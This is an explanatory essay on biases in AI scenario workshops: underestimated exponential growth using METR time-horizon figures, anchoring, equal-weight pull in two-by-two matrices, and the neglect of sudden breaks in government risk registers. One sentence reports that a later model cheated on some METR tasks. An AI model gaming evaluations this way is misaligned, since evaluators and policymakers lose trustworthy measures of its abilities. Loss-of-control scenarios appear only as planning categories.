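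In classic experiments on growth published in 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a rising series and asked them to extend it by intuition. In one example, a pollution index went from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so the index would reach about 22,000 five years later. Often, two-thirds of participants gave answers below a tenth of the correct value, or less than 2,200 in this example. The error increased with the rate of growth. Showing the series as a graph did not remove it, and neither special instructions about exponential growth nor daily experience with growing quantities improved the answers. Wagenaar and Han Timmers later found that extra data points did not help either. Updating a chart of AI progress every month instead of every year is therefore unlikely to improve a ministry's intuitions about growth.

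In experiments in March 2020, Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast found that Americans perceived the spread of the coronavirus as roughly linear. Unlike Wagenaar and Sagaria, they found that telling people to avoid this bias raised their estimates.

Whether a graph helps seems to depend on how it is drawn. Lorenzo Ciccione, Mathias Sablé-Meyer and Stanislas Dehaene asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. People extended straight lines accurately but underestimated exponential growth when the points were noisy. They did better with a smooth curve, or with a logarithmic axis, where each equal step multiplies the value by the same factor, so steady exponential growth forms a straight line. Doubling times also help. In an experiment by Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele, people made smaller errors about an epidemic when they read how often cases doubled instead of a daily growth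 rate.

All these participants relied on intuition. Anyone can avoid the error by doing the calculation, as Cotra did by working from doublings. But the calculation can't establish the right doubling time or whether the doubling will continue.

### A worked example with METR's figures

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs for the task. The Government Office for Science, citing METR, gives a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026.

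The horizon grew from 4 minutes to 12 hours in 23 months. That is a 180-fold increase, or about 7.5 doublings, so the horizon doubled about once every 3.1 months.

Someone who assumes linear growth would divide the increase of 716 minutes by 23 months and get 31 minutes a month. Over the next twelve months that adds just over 6 hours, giving about 18 hours in February 2027. Someone who assumes the doubling continues would expect 3.9 more doublings in those twelve months, which multiplies the horizon by 15 and gives about 180 hours.

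The two people used the same two measurements, but their answers differ by a factor of ten. The example illustrates the bias and is not a forecast, because it takes a growth rate from only two points and assumes that nothing changes. METR finds that an exponential curve fits its data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line, but that doesn't guarantee the trend will continue.

METR's newest results allow a rough check nine months in. By November 2026, the straight line had reached 17 hours and the doubling curve about 90. METR published an update that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months.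 A 40-hour week would be more than twice the straight-line figure and less than half the doubling-curve figure. The check is rough because METR had added longer tasks to its test by then.

Part of the overshoot may come from starting at 4 minutes. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks hardly become more difficult for AI between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Of the 7.5 doublings, about 2.9 fall in that easy stretch. If we ignore those and spread the other 4.6 over the full 23 months, the horizon doubles every 5 months and reaches about 63 hours in February 2027. Even this deliberately slow exponential estimate is three and a half times the straight-line answer.

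A workshop that remembers the 12-hour figure has anchored on the starting value, which is less certain than the rate of growth. Cotra gives the uncertainty range for that figure as 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the set of tasks it then used. For a later model that cheated on some tasks, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports METR estimates of about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. It found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but that a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

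METR's chart can also lead people to overestimate AI progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from benchmarks with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam argues that real work is messier than test tasks and that progress on it has been much slower. Officials estimating when AI could take over casework in a benefits office might pick too early a date if they start from METR's figures.

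### Evidence from scenario workshops

There is little direct evidence of anchoring inside scenario workshops. In the large experiments, individuals estimated quantities they could have looked up, and the studies of estate agents and courts concern single valuations or awards rather than sets of futures. Derbyshire and colleagues changed the word describing an extreme value, and Crawford changed how threatening a background text was. A direct test would give similar groups different starting figures, keep everything else the same, and compare the scenarios they write.

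Such a test could come out either way. Workshop participants argue, and someone may object that the starting figure is out of date, which could weaken its influence. But participants can't look up the correct answer, and Klein and colleagues found the smallest anchoring effect for the distance between two cities, which people probably already knew roughly. Few people have a comparable sense of what AI will be able to do in ten years, so a starting figure may influence them more.

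Much of a scenario is also not numerical, so an anchor is unlikely to decide whether a group thinks of a trade war or a new kind of monopoly. An anchor can have more influence when the group defines the ends of an axis, because participants then have to say how fast "fast" is, and the limit they choose applies to every story they write afterwards.

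## Two-by-two matrices and the pull towards equal weights

Once the ministry's group has fixed the ends of its two axes, it has four boxes of the same size and writes one story for each. The method, not any evidence about AI, led the group to study exactly four futures and give each a quarter of the afternoon. People who look at four equal boxes may also start to think of them as about equally likely. Psychologists have tested that tendency fairly thoroughly, though often with questions about the weather, sport, share prices and similar topics.

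### Why planners like the matrix

Pierre Wack drew an early scenario matrix in 1968, while director of economics at Shell's French company. According to *Exploring the Use of Scenarios*, a guide for practitioners, one axis was the availability of natural gas (large or small) and the other was France's oil regime (liberalised or unchanged). No notes survive to explain why Wack chose those two. *The Current state of scenario development* (2007) reports that consultants later made the matrix their default for all scenario work. Millett called it the "gold standard of corporate scenario generation".

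The matrix is attractive mostly for practical reasons. Futuribles' *Scenario Building* mentions speed, flexibility and group diversity, and adds that planners often use the matrix to check whether a policy works in a range of environments. A dozen officials who have never met can fill one in without a computer model, and a minister can see from a single page how the four scenarios differ.

The matrix also leads a group to write stories that nobody proposed. In a worked example from UNDP, the United Nations' development agency, the axes are social cohesion and the speed of technology adoption. Fast adoption produces a thriving digital society if cohesion is high, and a fragmented world of "tech elites and marginalized communities" if it is low. A group working without a matrix might never have thought of that lopsided future, but here it must write a story for every combination. This is an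 advantage of the method, provided that the chosen axes allow for fast or lopsided futures.

### What the matrix assumes

A planner who uses the matrix assumes that two factors are enough. In *N-Factorial Scenarios*, Roth, Kiškienė and colleagues (2024) find that under the standard instructions by George Wright and George Cairns, a third factor can only replace one of the two already chosen. If the ministry's group thinks the reliability of AI systems matters nearly as much as speed and access, it can mention reliability in the stories, but it won't have two stories that differ only in how reliable the systems are. Getting such pairs requires a method with more factors, such as morphological analysis.

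The next assumption is that two poles cover each factor. Roth and colleagues test this on a published matrix, "Four Scenarios for the Digital Transformation", in which one axis runs from laissez-faire policy to a state that actively builds new economic systems. They object that the axis covers only part of the range of possible regimes, since it leaves out central planning. They also argue that each pole is a separate yes-or-no question. The four poles then allow sixteen combinations, of which the matrix shows four. Some of the other twelve may make little sense, such as a government that is both laissez-faire and heavily interventionist. But the objection about range also applies to the ministry, which described concentrated access as control by one or two firms. A future in which a single government controls the best systems would concentrate access just as much, yet it fits none of the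 four boxes as written.

The two factors are also supposed to be independent. To see what can go wrong, suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.4 for fast progress. If progress is fast, concentrated access has a probability of 0.8, perhaps because the leading firm pulls away before its rivals can copy it. If progress is slow, the probability is only 0.3. The four boxes then have these probabilities:

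- fast and concentrated: 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32
- fast and dispersed: 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08
- slow and concentrated: 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18
- slow and dispersed: 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42

Speed and access are clearly not independent here. Yet they would probably pass Wright and Cairns's check, which is to ask whether the team finds any of the four combinations implausible. Even the least likely combination has an 8 per cent chance, which most people would call plausible. If the group then treated speed and access as independent, it would multiply the 0.4 probability of fast progress by the 0.5 overall probability of concentration and get 0.20 for the fast, concentrated future, which is more than a third too low.

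If a matrix fails the check because the team finds a box implausible, Wright and Cairns advise merging the two factors and bringing in another. The ministry's merged axis would run from "slow and dispersed" to "fast and concentrated", so its matrix would leave out the future in which AI advances slowly but one firm ends up with most of the gains. That future has an 18 per cent chance in this example.

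The four equal boxes of a two-by-two matrix can lead planners to give each scenario equal attention. Some planners defend this, as Millett explained, because managers who know which scenario is most likely may plan only for that one. The defence works well for a policy that succeeds in all four scenarios, since their probabilities then make no difference. It works less well for an expensive policy that helps in one scenario and wastes money in the other three, because a ministry needs some idea of how likely that scenario is before deciding whether to pay for it.

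### Grid or frames

Planners disagree about what the boxes in the matrix are. Ramirez and Wilkinson (2014), in *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method*, argue that the method is less simple than it looks. They contrast two interpretations used within the intuitive-logics school, one that treats the matrix as a grid and another that treats it as a set of frames. *Exploring the Use of Scenarios* illustrates the difference with axis labels, such as "yes" and "no" or "on" and "off" for a grid, and "more" and "less" for frames.

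A grid is useful because its boxes don't overlap. If the ministry defines fast progress as a doubling of capability at least every six months, everyone can agree afterwards whether progress was fast, and it makes sense to ask for four probabilities that add up to 1. But the cutoff is arbitrary. A doubling time of seven months would count as slow, although hardly anyone would notice the difference. The guide also warns that absolute labels easily lead to a good scenario, a bad one and the status quo.

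With frames, nobody has to draw that line. Each box is a way of looking at a world with more of one thing and less of another, and participants can put a detail on the border between two boxes if it belongs in both. This suits a group that wants to explore how life would differ. It also fits the guide's advice to make the two ends of an axis different in kind and describe each with three or four short points. But a box without sharp borders has no definite probability. If the ministry reads its matrix this way, events can't confirm or refute an official's claim that the fast, concentrated future has a 10 per cent chance.

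Many matrices mix the two. Wack's had a question of degree on one axis (how much gas) and close to a yes-or-no question on the other (liberalised or not). Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, similarly question whether planners have to choose between plausibility and probability. The choice matters here because the experiments on equal weights mostly asked people for probabilities of well-defined events, so they apply directly to grids. They apply to frames only if people divide their attention the way they divide probability.

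### How a list of categories changes probabilities

Suppose you ask someone who hasn't seen a forecast how likely it is that next Sunday will be hotter than any other day of the week. They may think of two possibilities, that Sunday will be the hottest day and that it won't, and start from one half. If you ask instead how likely it is that the hottest day of the week will be Sunday, they may think of seven days and start from one seventh, even though the event is the same. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, found that people's answers leaned towards whichever starting point the wording suggested.

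Probability judgements shift towards equal shares for whatever categories the possibilities are divided into, which psychologists call partition dependence. In one of Fox and Rottenstreich's experiments, 94 people judged the probability of three events, including a sports result and a rise in a share price. Among those whose question prompted them to think of all the rivals (seven days, ten teams or thirty companies), 49 per cent gave roughly the equal share, compared with 19 per cent of those who read the either-or version.

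To rule out the possibility that questions that bring many rivals to mind make any event sound unlikely, Fox and Rottenstreich asked how likely it was that the warmest day of the week would fall on a weekday. Five of the seven days are weekdays, so counting days gives 71 per cent, which is higher than one half. The average answer rose, as expected, from 61 per cent with the either-or wording to 72 per cent with the wording that brought many rivals to mind.

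The effect also appeared when people had relevant information. Participants read part of a reference that described a job applicant as bright and hardworking but a little set in her ways. Their median estimate of her chance of an offer was 40 per cent with the either-or wording and 23 per cent when the wording brought the other applicants to mind. In the last experiment, people chose between a guaranteed $10 and a bet that paid $50 if one company's shares rose more than those of the other 29 companies in an index. Of those given the either-or wording, 23 per cent took the bet, compared with 11 per cent of the other group.

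In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) ran five studies and found that even top decision analysts, whose job includes getting probabilities out of other people, were susceptible to this bias. It shrank as people knew more about the subject. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start from equal shares and adjust too little, which is Tversky and Kahneman's account of anchoring with equal shares as the anchor. Röseler and colleagues have found no sign of that kind of adjustment in anchoring, so the explanation may be wrong here as well, but the evidence for the effect doesn't depend on it.

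Fox and Clemen also connect their results to older work on fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways something can break down. When researchers removed some branches from a tree, people moved too little of those branches' probability to the branch for "all other causes". People could likewise give too little probability to futures outside a scenario set, even with a footnote about other possible futures.

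Asking for ranges instead of single probabilities doesn't remove the problem. In the two studies in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, untrained people gave lower and upper probabilities, and their answers still depended on how the possibilities were divided.

### How strong the pull is

A simple model describes the effect. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* treats a judged probability as a linear mix of the support for an event and a prior belief that all the events are equally likely. With *n* categories, this becomes:

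judged probability = (1 − *w*) × *p* + *w* × (1/*n*)

Here *p* is the probability the evidence supports, and *w* is the weight a person gives to equal shares. Someone with *w* = 0 follows the evidence alone, and someone with *w* = 1 gives every category the same probability regardless of the evidence.

The best recent data on the size of the pull come from Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*. They registered their plan in advance and repeated four of the original experiments with 603 Americans recruited online. Half the participants read either-or wordings throughout, and the other half read wordings that brought a whole class of possibilities to mind.

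| Event | Equal share: either-or / class wording | Average answer: either-or / class wording | Effect size (*d*) | Implied *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day next week | 50% / 14% | 31.9% / 26.7% | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Michigan wins a seven-team lacrosse title | 50% / 14% | 27.7% / 25.1% | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| IBM's shares rise the most out of 30 | 50% / 3% | 19.8% / 18.0% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
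| The warmest day is a weekday | 50% / 71% | 56.8% / 66.9% | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| K.T. gets a job offer | 50% / 10% | 59.9% / 47.5% | 0.40 | 0.31 |

The last column is a rough calculation from the model, and Ding and Feldman don't report it. Participants were randomly assigned to a wording, so the evidence they had in mind should be the same in both groups on average. In the model, any gap between the groups' answers then comes from the difference in equal shares. For Sunday, the answers differ by 5.3 percentage points and the equal shares by 35.7, and 5.3 ÷ 35.7 is about 0.15.

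These weights are probably too low, because a question's wording doesn't control how people divide up the possibilities. About a third of the people who read the either-or question about Sunday still gave an answer close to one seventh, presumably because they counted the days anyway.

All five averages moved in the predicted direction, but most of the effects were smaller than in 2003. The IBM effect was not statistically significant, and the lacrosse effect was significant on only one of two tests. The bet did not replicate at all, with 21 per cent taking it under the either-or wording and 24 per cent under the other. Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful because three of the four experiments worked. They could count the experiment with three events as one of those only by deciding, after seeing the data, that two events out of three were enough. FORRT's *Partition Priming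 in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, records the result as "mixed", which seems fair.

The failure with IBM may be related to the order of the questions. People who answered the IBM question first gave averages of 22 per cent with the either-or wording and 14 per cent with the class wording, a much wider gap than in the full sample. This result comes from a subgroup, and only one of two tests met the stricter threshold that Ding and Feldman had set for it. If it is right, the first probabilities a facilitator asks for may be the most distorted.

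### The ministry's four boxes

Suppose the ministry's officials give half their weight to equal shares. With four boxes, each equal share is 0.25, so the probability of the fast, concentrated future falls from 0.32 to 0.5 × 0.32 + 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.285. A weight of one half is at the top of the range in the table above, but the bias is larger when people know less, and officials know much less about AI in ten years than most people know about the weather. The last column shows a weaker pull for comparison.

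| Future | Evidence | Pulled with *w* = 0.5 | Pulled with *w* = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and concentrated | 0.32 | 0.285 | 0.31 |
| Fast and dispersed | 0.08 | 0.165 | 0.11 |
| Slow and concentrated | 0.18 | 0.215 | 0.19 |
| Slow and dispersed | 0.42 | 0.335 | 0.39 |

The fast, concentrated future loses a little probability. But the total probability of fast progress rises, from 0.40 to 0.45 with the stronger pull, because half of the boxes involve fast progress and the evidence supported a probability below one half. The total probability of concentration stays at 0.50.

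The link between the speed of progress and the spread of access is distorted most. On the evidence, access has a 20 per cent chance of staying dispersed if progress is fast. After the stronger pull, that chance is 0.165 ÷ 0.45, or about 37 per cent. An official who believes the second figure has less reason to prepare competition law for a sudden leap in AI, even though the official now thinks a leap is more likely.

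Asking about the link directly may not help much. Fox and Levav found in *Partition–Edit–Count* that people typically judge a conditional probability by dividing up the possibilities, crossing out those the condition excludes and counting what remains. If a facilitator says "Assume that progress is fast. How likely is concentration?", a participant can cross out the two slow boxes, see two left and answer one half, even though the evidence supports 0.8.

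### Why it matters whether a future is on the list

Under this model, the pull raises the probability of any listed future that has less than an equal share and lowers that of any with more. Suppose a future in which one firm gains control of nearly all advanced AI within a year has a 5 per cent chance, and the ministry includes it in a set of five. The equal share is 20 per cent, so a pull with a weight of 0.5 raises the future's probability to 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 20, or 12.5 per cent. A weight of 0.15 still raises it to a little over 7 per cent. If the ministry leaves the future out, it is given no probability, and its 5 per cent is spread over the others.

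Whoever designs the set of scenarios can therefore change the probabilities without discussing the evidence. Half the boxes in the ministry's matrix describe fast progress, and after a half-weight pull, officials give fast progress a probability of 0.45. If the ministry instead wrote five scenarios and made only one of them fast, the same officials with the same evidence would give it 0.30. Splitting a box raises the total probability of the future it describes. Suppose the ministry divides the fast, concentrated future into one version in which a firm is in control and another in which a government is, each with a probability of 0.16 before the pull. There are now five boxes, and each version rises to 0.18. Together they have 0.36, which is more than the 0.32 the evidence supports and the 0.285 that officials gave the single box.

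The wording of the facilitator's question also affects the estimate. If the facilitator points to the fast, concentrated box and asks only "How likely is this one?", participants may think of two possibilities, this future and everything else. The equal share is then one half, and the judged probability rises to 0.41.

Partition dependence therefore gives only limited support to the idea that biases push against fast and lopsided futures. It leads people to underweight these futures when the organisers leave them out, when they make up a small part of a long list, or when they are more likely than an equal split would suggest. But an official who privately gives fast progress a 10 per cent chance would probably take it more seriously after a day with a matrix in which two of the four boxes describe fast progress.

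### What nobody has tested

In all these experiments, individuals gave numbers or made choices, usually about events that would be settled within days. Participants in a scenario workshop talk for hours, write stories and often never state a probability. They plausibly drift towards equal weights too, but Millett's observation that teams favour the scenarios they find most interesting suggests otherwise. Both could be true of the same group if its members think the four futures are equally likely but still spend most of the day on one.

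Ding and Feldman describe earlier research on how people divide things other than probability, in which people spread their choices across whatever groups the experimenter had formed. Experienced recruiters, for example, picked candidates of more varied nationalities when the candidates were grouped by nationality, and from more varied universities when they were grouped by university. A ministry that divides a preparedness budget among four boxes might do the same. But attempts to replicate this research have had mixed results. One team repeated an experiment in which people chose sweets from several bowls and found no such effect, whereas Feldman and another colleague report successfully replicating the article that experiment came from.

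The matrix itself is enough to explain the symmetric results, because two axes with two poles each always give four boxes, whatever planners prefer. Direct evidence that planners like symmetric axes because they feel tidy or fair is hard to find, and practitioners' advice to each other is about other things. Serious Insights' *The Scenario Planning Matrix* recommends axes whose poles diverge and whose ideas make good stories. *Exploring the Use of Scenarios* suggests that the two ends of an axis should differ in kind, which if anything leads away from symmetry.

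## Why scenario sets leave out sudden breaks

The ministry's matrix has no axis for discontinuity, so the group can follow every step of the method and still write all four stories as smooth paths from today. Researchers who study scenario sets have long complained that groups do this. Judging the complaint requires a definition of "break", because people use the word for several different things.

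### Breaks, fast growth and thresholds

A discontinuity is a sudden break from a trend, so growth that stays on trend does not count, however fast it is. Suppose the length of tasks that AI systems can do has doubled every four months for five years. Another year of doubling at that rate would be fast growth, but it would continue the trend. If a new training method increased the length fiftyfold in a single month, that would be a discontinuity, because the same increase would have taken almost two years at the old rate.

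A steady trend can also have sudden effects when it crosses a threshold. Suppose a benefits agency lets software decide claims alone once it makes fewer mistakes than the agency's clerks, who get 3 per cent of claims wrong. The software's error rate falls by a third each year, from 9 per cent to 6, then 4, then 2.7. For two years no clerk is affected. In the third year the software becomes more accurate than the clerks, and the agency hands over its whole caseload within months. Staffing drops suddenly, even though the error rate has fallen at the same pace throughout.

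Whether there is a break depends on which quantity you plot. *Global Discontinuity* (2023), a review of global social and environmental scenarios, also reserves the term "discontinuity" for lasting changes in how a system works, which excludes shocks after which things return to their old course. A week-long failure of a major AI service would not qualify, however much damage it did.

These distinctions affect how much blame an exercise deserves. The ministry's officials could foresee the fast growth by extending a trend line, and the threshold by comparing the software's error rate with the clerks'. If they miss either, they have overlooked something they could have worked out. They can't work out the fiftyfold jump this way, so they can at most allow for the possibility.

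### What reviews of scenario sets have found

Van Notten (2005), in the doctoral thesis *Writing on the Wall*, concluded that scenario developers do not routinely consider discontinuity, even though scenarios are in theory a good way to explore it. Van Notten also found that organisations needed a "culture of curiosity" about possible breaks to get the full benefit of a study, and that commissioning one to get insights about the future was not enough. In joint work quoted in *Global Discontinuity*, van Notten and colleagues observed that discontinuity has a "generally negative connotation" for scenario developers.

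Later reviews are harsher. In *Excluded futures*, Raskin and Swart (2020) argued that global assessments for climate, biodiversity and energy policy concentrate on futures that unfold gradually from current trends, a pattern they called "continuity bias". *Global Discontinuity* traces the history from the 1970s and finds that almost all global scenarios treat discontinuity weakly, especially once modellers quantify the scenarios. It makes an exception for the Global Scenarios Group, which in the 1990s included futures of social breakdown and of deep positive change alongside conventional ones. When climate researchers designed their current main scenarios in the 2010s, some colleagues urged them to include radical political change or faster technological change than expected, but they largely did not follow this advice.

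This evidence doesn't include a count of how many scenario sets contain a break. *Global Discontinuity* calls its history "broad-brush" and bases its explanations on its authors' collective experience. One author works at the Tellus Institute, which helped set up the Global Scenarios Group, so the favourable verdict on that group isn't independent. Two reviewers pointed out that business and military planners may pay more attention to surprises. The reviews are a reason to check AI scenario sets for the same gap, but they don't show that it exists there.

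*Trouble on the horizon*, a paper on forecasting biological invasions, reports that an earlier scan of future challenges for that field did not anticipate a global pandemic or the rise of AI. The scan identified military conflict as an issue, but not in Europe.

Planners do include some sudden breaks, often ones that have just happened. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) notes that 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios used in the United States in the mid-2000s concerned terrorism. Wright and Goodwin observe that scenarios tend to include whatever the media are worrying about. After a major AI accident, a ministry's next workshop would probably include a scenario very like it.

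### How a workshop filters breaks out

Even if one of the ministry's officials proposes the fiftyfold jump, the group could drop it at any of several later stages without anybody deciding that sudden breaks don't matter.

The group will probably ask whether the jump is plausible. Derbyshire and colleagues cite research in which scenario participants judged plausibility by their own past experience. That test puts unprecedented events at a disadvantage. The house-price half of their own experiment gives an idea of the size of the effect. Participants gave high and low values for a year later, from a starting price of about £264,000. The gap between the two averaged roughly £190,000 for "surprising" values, £90,000 for "plausible" ones and £75,000 for "probable" ones. One comparison found the "plausible" range wider than the "probable" range for house prices, but not for coronavirus deaths.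 The experiment concerned extreme values of a familiar quantity, so it doesn't show how people would treat a new kind of event.

Aiming for consistency can also exclude sudden breaks. Overcoming Bias' *Rah Simple Scenarios* describes the usual aim as a modest number of story-like, internally consistent futures that portray an equilibrium rather than a transition. A break is a transition, so a portrait of the world in 2036 can easily miss it. Checking whether pairs of outcomes are compatible can make this worse. The ministry might rule out a future in which most organisations use freely downloadable models and one firm controls all the best systems, because the two can't both be true at once. But the first could be true until 2031 and the second from 2032, so the group would have removed the break by treating ten years as a single moment.

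The rule that each event needs a cause also filters out some sudden breaks. Wright and Goodwin explain that the intuitive-logics method leaves out events that participants can't connect to the present through a chain of causes. One of them ran regular exercises for a large British defence company, where participants sometimes proposed meteor collisions or alien invasions. The method excludes a large meteor strike even though such strikes are physically possible. Wright and Goodwin add that participants may then discount events outside the chains they have drawn.

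New inventions are especially hard to forecast, a point Wright and Goodwin take from Nassim Taleb. A medieval scholar forecasting the future would have had to think of electricity and the aeroplane, and anybody who could fully describe an invention could start building it. The ministry's officials likewise can't explain how the new training method works, but they can write that somebody finds a method fifty times as effective and describe what follows. Requiring a causal story therefore rules out a break only if the facilitator insists on a detailed mechanism.

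Finally, someone has to choose which ideas to keep, as the Government Office for Science did when it cut 32 combinations to five for its AI scenario set. Voting puts breaks at a disadvantage even when everyone present takes them seriously. Suppose each of the ministry's twelve officials has three votes, and gives one to each of the same two familiar uncertainties and the third to the break they fear most. Each familiar uncertainty gets twelve votes. If the officials fear twelve different breaks, each break gets one vote and all twelve are dropped, even though breaks received a third of the votes.

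A requirement for consensus is stricter still, because one objection can be enough to exclude a break. *Global Discontinuity* attributes much of the continuity in climate scenarios to the need for agreement among cautious governments, and reports that this even prevented imaginative scenario titles. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, which governments did not control, had more freedom. The review also cites computer models as a cause, because smooth equations fitted to past data can't produce a break unless the modelers add one. This second cause matters less for AI exercises that consist only of stories.

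### Limits on likelihood and horizon: the UK's risk assessment

Some official exercises have explicit rules for which risks to leave out. The UK government keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the assessment excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. They argue that this rules out the kind of novel, uncertain risk that advanced AI poses. Their sources for the rule date from 2018 and 2021, and the government has since changed its method.

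Under the older criteria, in official guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), a risk needed a "credible possibility" of occurring within two years. This generally meant evidence of at least a 1-in-100,000 chance in the next year. But officials could also include an attack if they had credible evidence that somebody had the intent and capability to carry it out and that the country was vulnerable. Risks that failed the test went on a list for later review. The account by Mengesha and colleagues is broadly right about the older method, though it leaves out the exception for attacks.

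In its 2022 assessment, the UK government extended the horizon to five years for accidents and natural hazards and stopped including long-term "chronic" risks (Cabinet Office, *About the National Risk Register*). *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026) keeps both changes.

| | Older guidance | 2026 guide |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Two years | Five years for accidents and natural hazards, two for malicious acts |
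| Minimum likelihood | Generally 1 in 100,000 in the next year, with an exception for credible attackers | None stated; the lowest band is anything under 0.2 per cent over the whole period |
| Chronic risks | In the same assessment | In a separate analysis |

The old minimum probability of 1 in 100,000 a year would exclude few of the AI breaks that people seriously worry about. For example, a 1 per cent chance of such a break over the next decade is about 1 in 1,000 a year, a hundred times that minimum.

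Other rules probably matter more. The older guidance let officials set a risk aside if there was "not enough evidence to be able to assess it", which is true of most unprecedented events. Under the current method, each entry describes the worst plausible version of a risk after leaving out "highly unlikely extremes", so the register can include a break in a milder form. The five-year horizon also delays some entries. If a steady trend will cross a dangerous threshold in eight years, officials have no reason to include the event for another three.

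The division into acute and chronic risks may matter most for AI. The guide defines chronic risks as continuous challenges that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life, and gives the evolving impact of AI as an example. A sudden jump in what AI can do does not fit that description well. Departments must show how AI and other chronic risks could contribute to emergencies, and the 2026 register notes that AI can make cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. But both treat AI mostly as something that worsens known emergencies.

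A scenario missing from the National Risk Register may still appear elsewhere in government. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the technology department's own AI risk register already included them, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government also published a separate assessment of 26 chronic risks in 2025. Anyone who read only the National Risk Register would therefore overestimate how much the government leaves out. But a local emergency planner who works from the National Risk Register will not find a loss-of-control scenario to plan for.

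### Are breaks too rare to include?

Leaving out sudden breaks may be sensible, because most trends continue from one year to the next and a planner who predicted a break every year would nearly always be wrong. Van Notten replies that disruption is common in history, noting that few Europeans in 1980 expected the collapse of communism, a reunited Germany or a single currency. Derbyshire and colleagues also call sudden jumps common. But a list of famous surprises can't show how often trends break, because it leaves out the trends that continued.

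The research group AI Impacts tried to measure how often technology advances in sudden jumps. It examined nearly forty historical trends and found ten events, including the first nuclear weapons, that each added more than a century of progress at the previous rate. The researchers had chosen many of the trends because they seemed likely to contain a jump, so breaks of this size are probably rarer in technology as a whole.

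That supports the objection for any single trend. Suppose a trend has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a large break each year, or about 1 per cent over a decade. The ministry would be right not to expect one in chip prices, for example. But if its plan depends on twenty such trends, and they are independent, there is about an 18 per cent chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) that at least one breaks within ten years and a scenario set with no breaks turns out wrong.

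A century of progress is also a very demanding standard for AI. If capability doubles every four months, a jump equal to two years of progress multiplies it by 64. Such a jump would hardly register in a study of ships or bridges, but it could cause serious trouble for a ministry that takes three years to pass a law. The historical count is therefore weak evidence of how often breaks large enough to upset AI policy will occur. It also has no bearing on fast growth or thresholds, which don't require a break in the underlying trend.

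Even a rare break may be worth preparing for if it would do enough damage. By the same calculation as for the fast, concentrated future, a plan that cuts the cost of a €200 billion crisis by a tenth is worth up to €200 million if the crisis has a 1 per cent chance of happening in the next ten years.

But high stakes don't justify preparing for everything. If the crisis had a likelihood of 1 in 100,000 a year, its chance over the decade would be about 0.01 per cent and the expected saving only €2 million. Wright and Goodwin themselves think it is impossible to prepare for every possible scenario. Setting a minimum likelihood is a reasonable way to save effort when officials can estimate how likely a scenario is, but it gives a false sense of precision when they can't. In *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, Hilton told a House of Lords committee that the UK was probably poorly prepared for risks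 whose likelihood is hard to estimate.

The government answers that it doesn't need to list every cause because it prepares for consequences that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties or the loss of essential services. A ministry could reasonably leave the fiftyfold jump out of its scenarios if its emergency plans would work anyway. The pandemic shows how this can fail. Influenza was at the top of the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but as Mengesha and colleagues recount, the preparations did not allow for people spreading COVID-19 without symptoms.

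Mengesha and colleagues also rated how necessary 13 government capabilities would be in different AI crises. They judged up to 12 of them indispensable in some scenarios where people lose control of AI. They thought governments could improvise more easily in biological and cyber crises, where existing institutions would help, than after a loss of control or a seizure of power. These are early results, since the team did the rating itself and covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, each rated at most twice. But they suggest that general emergency plans would cover some AI crises much better than others.

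### Incentives to ignore a break

The incentives behind "predictable surprises", in which people know of a risk and still don't act, are particularly strong when a break is unlikely in any one year. Suppose a minister expects to stay in office for two years and accepts that a sudden AI crisis has a 5 per cent chance of happening in the next ten. The chance that it happens during those two years is only about 1 per cent. The minister would have to pay for preparations from this year's budget, with a 99 per cent chance of having nothing to show for them before leaving office, and nobody would know if they had prevented the crisis altogether.

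Wright and Goodwin add that people with a stake in present arrangements may block preventive measures, and that organisations tend to protect the status quo and change in small steps even when they need a large one. An official who knows that the ministry will never fund a major reorganisation has little reason to propose a scenario that calls for one. Raskin and Swart also note that decision makers prefer conventional futures. Consultants who want another contract may therefore supply conventional scenarios.

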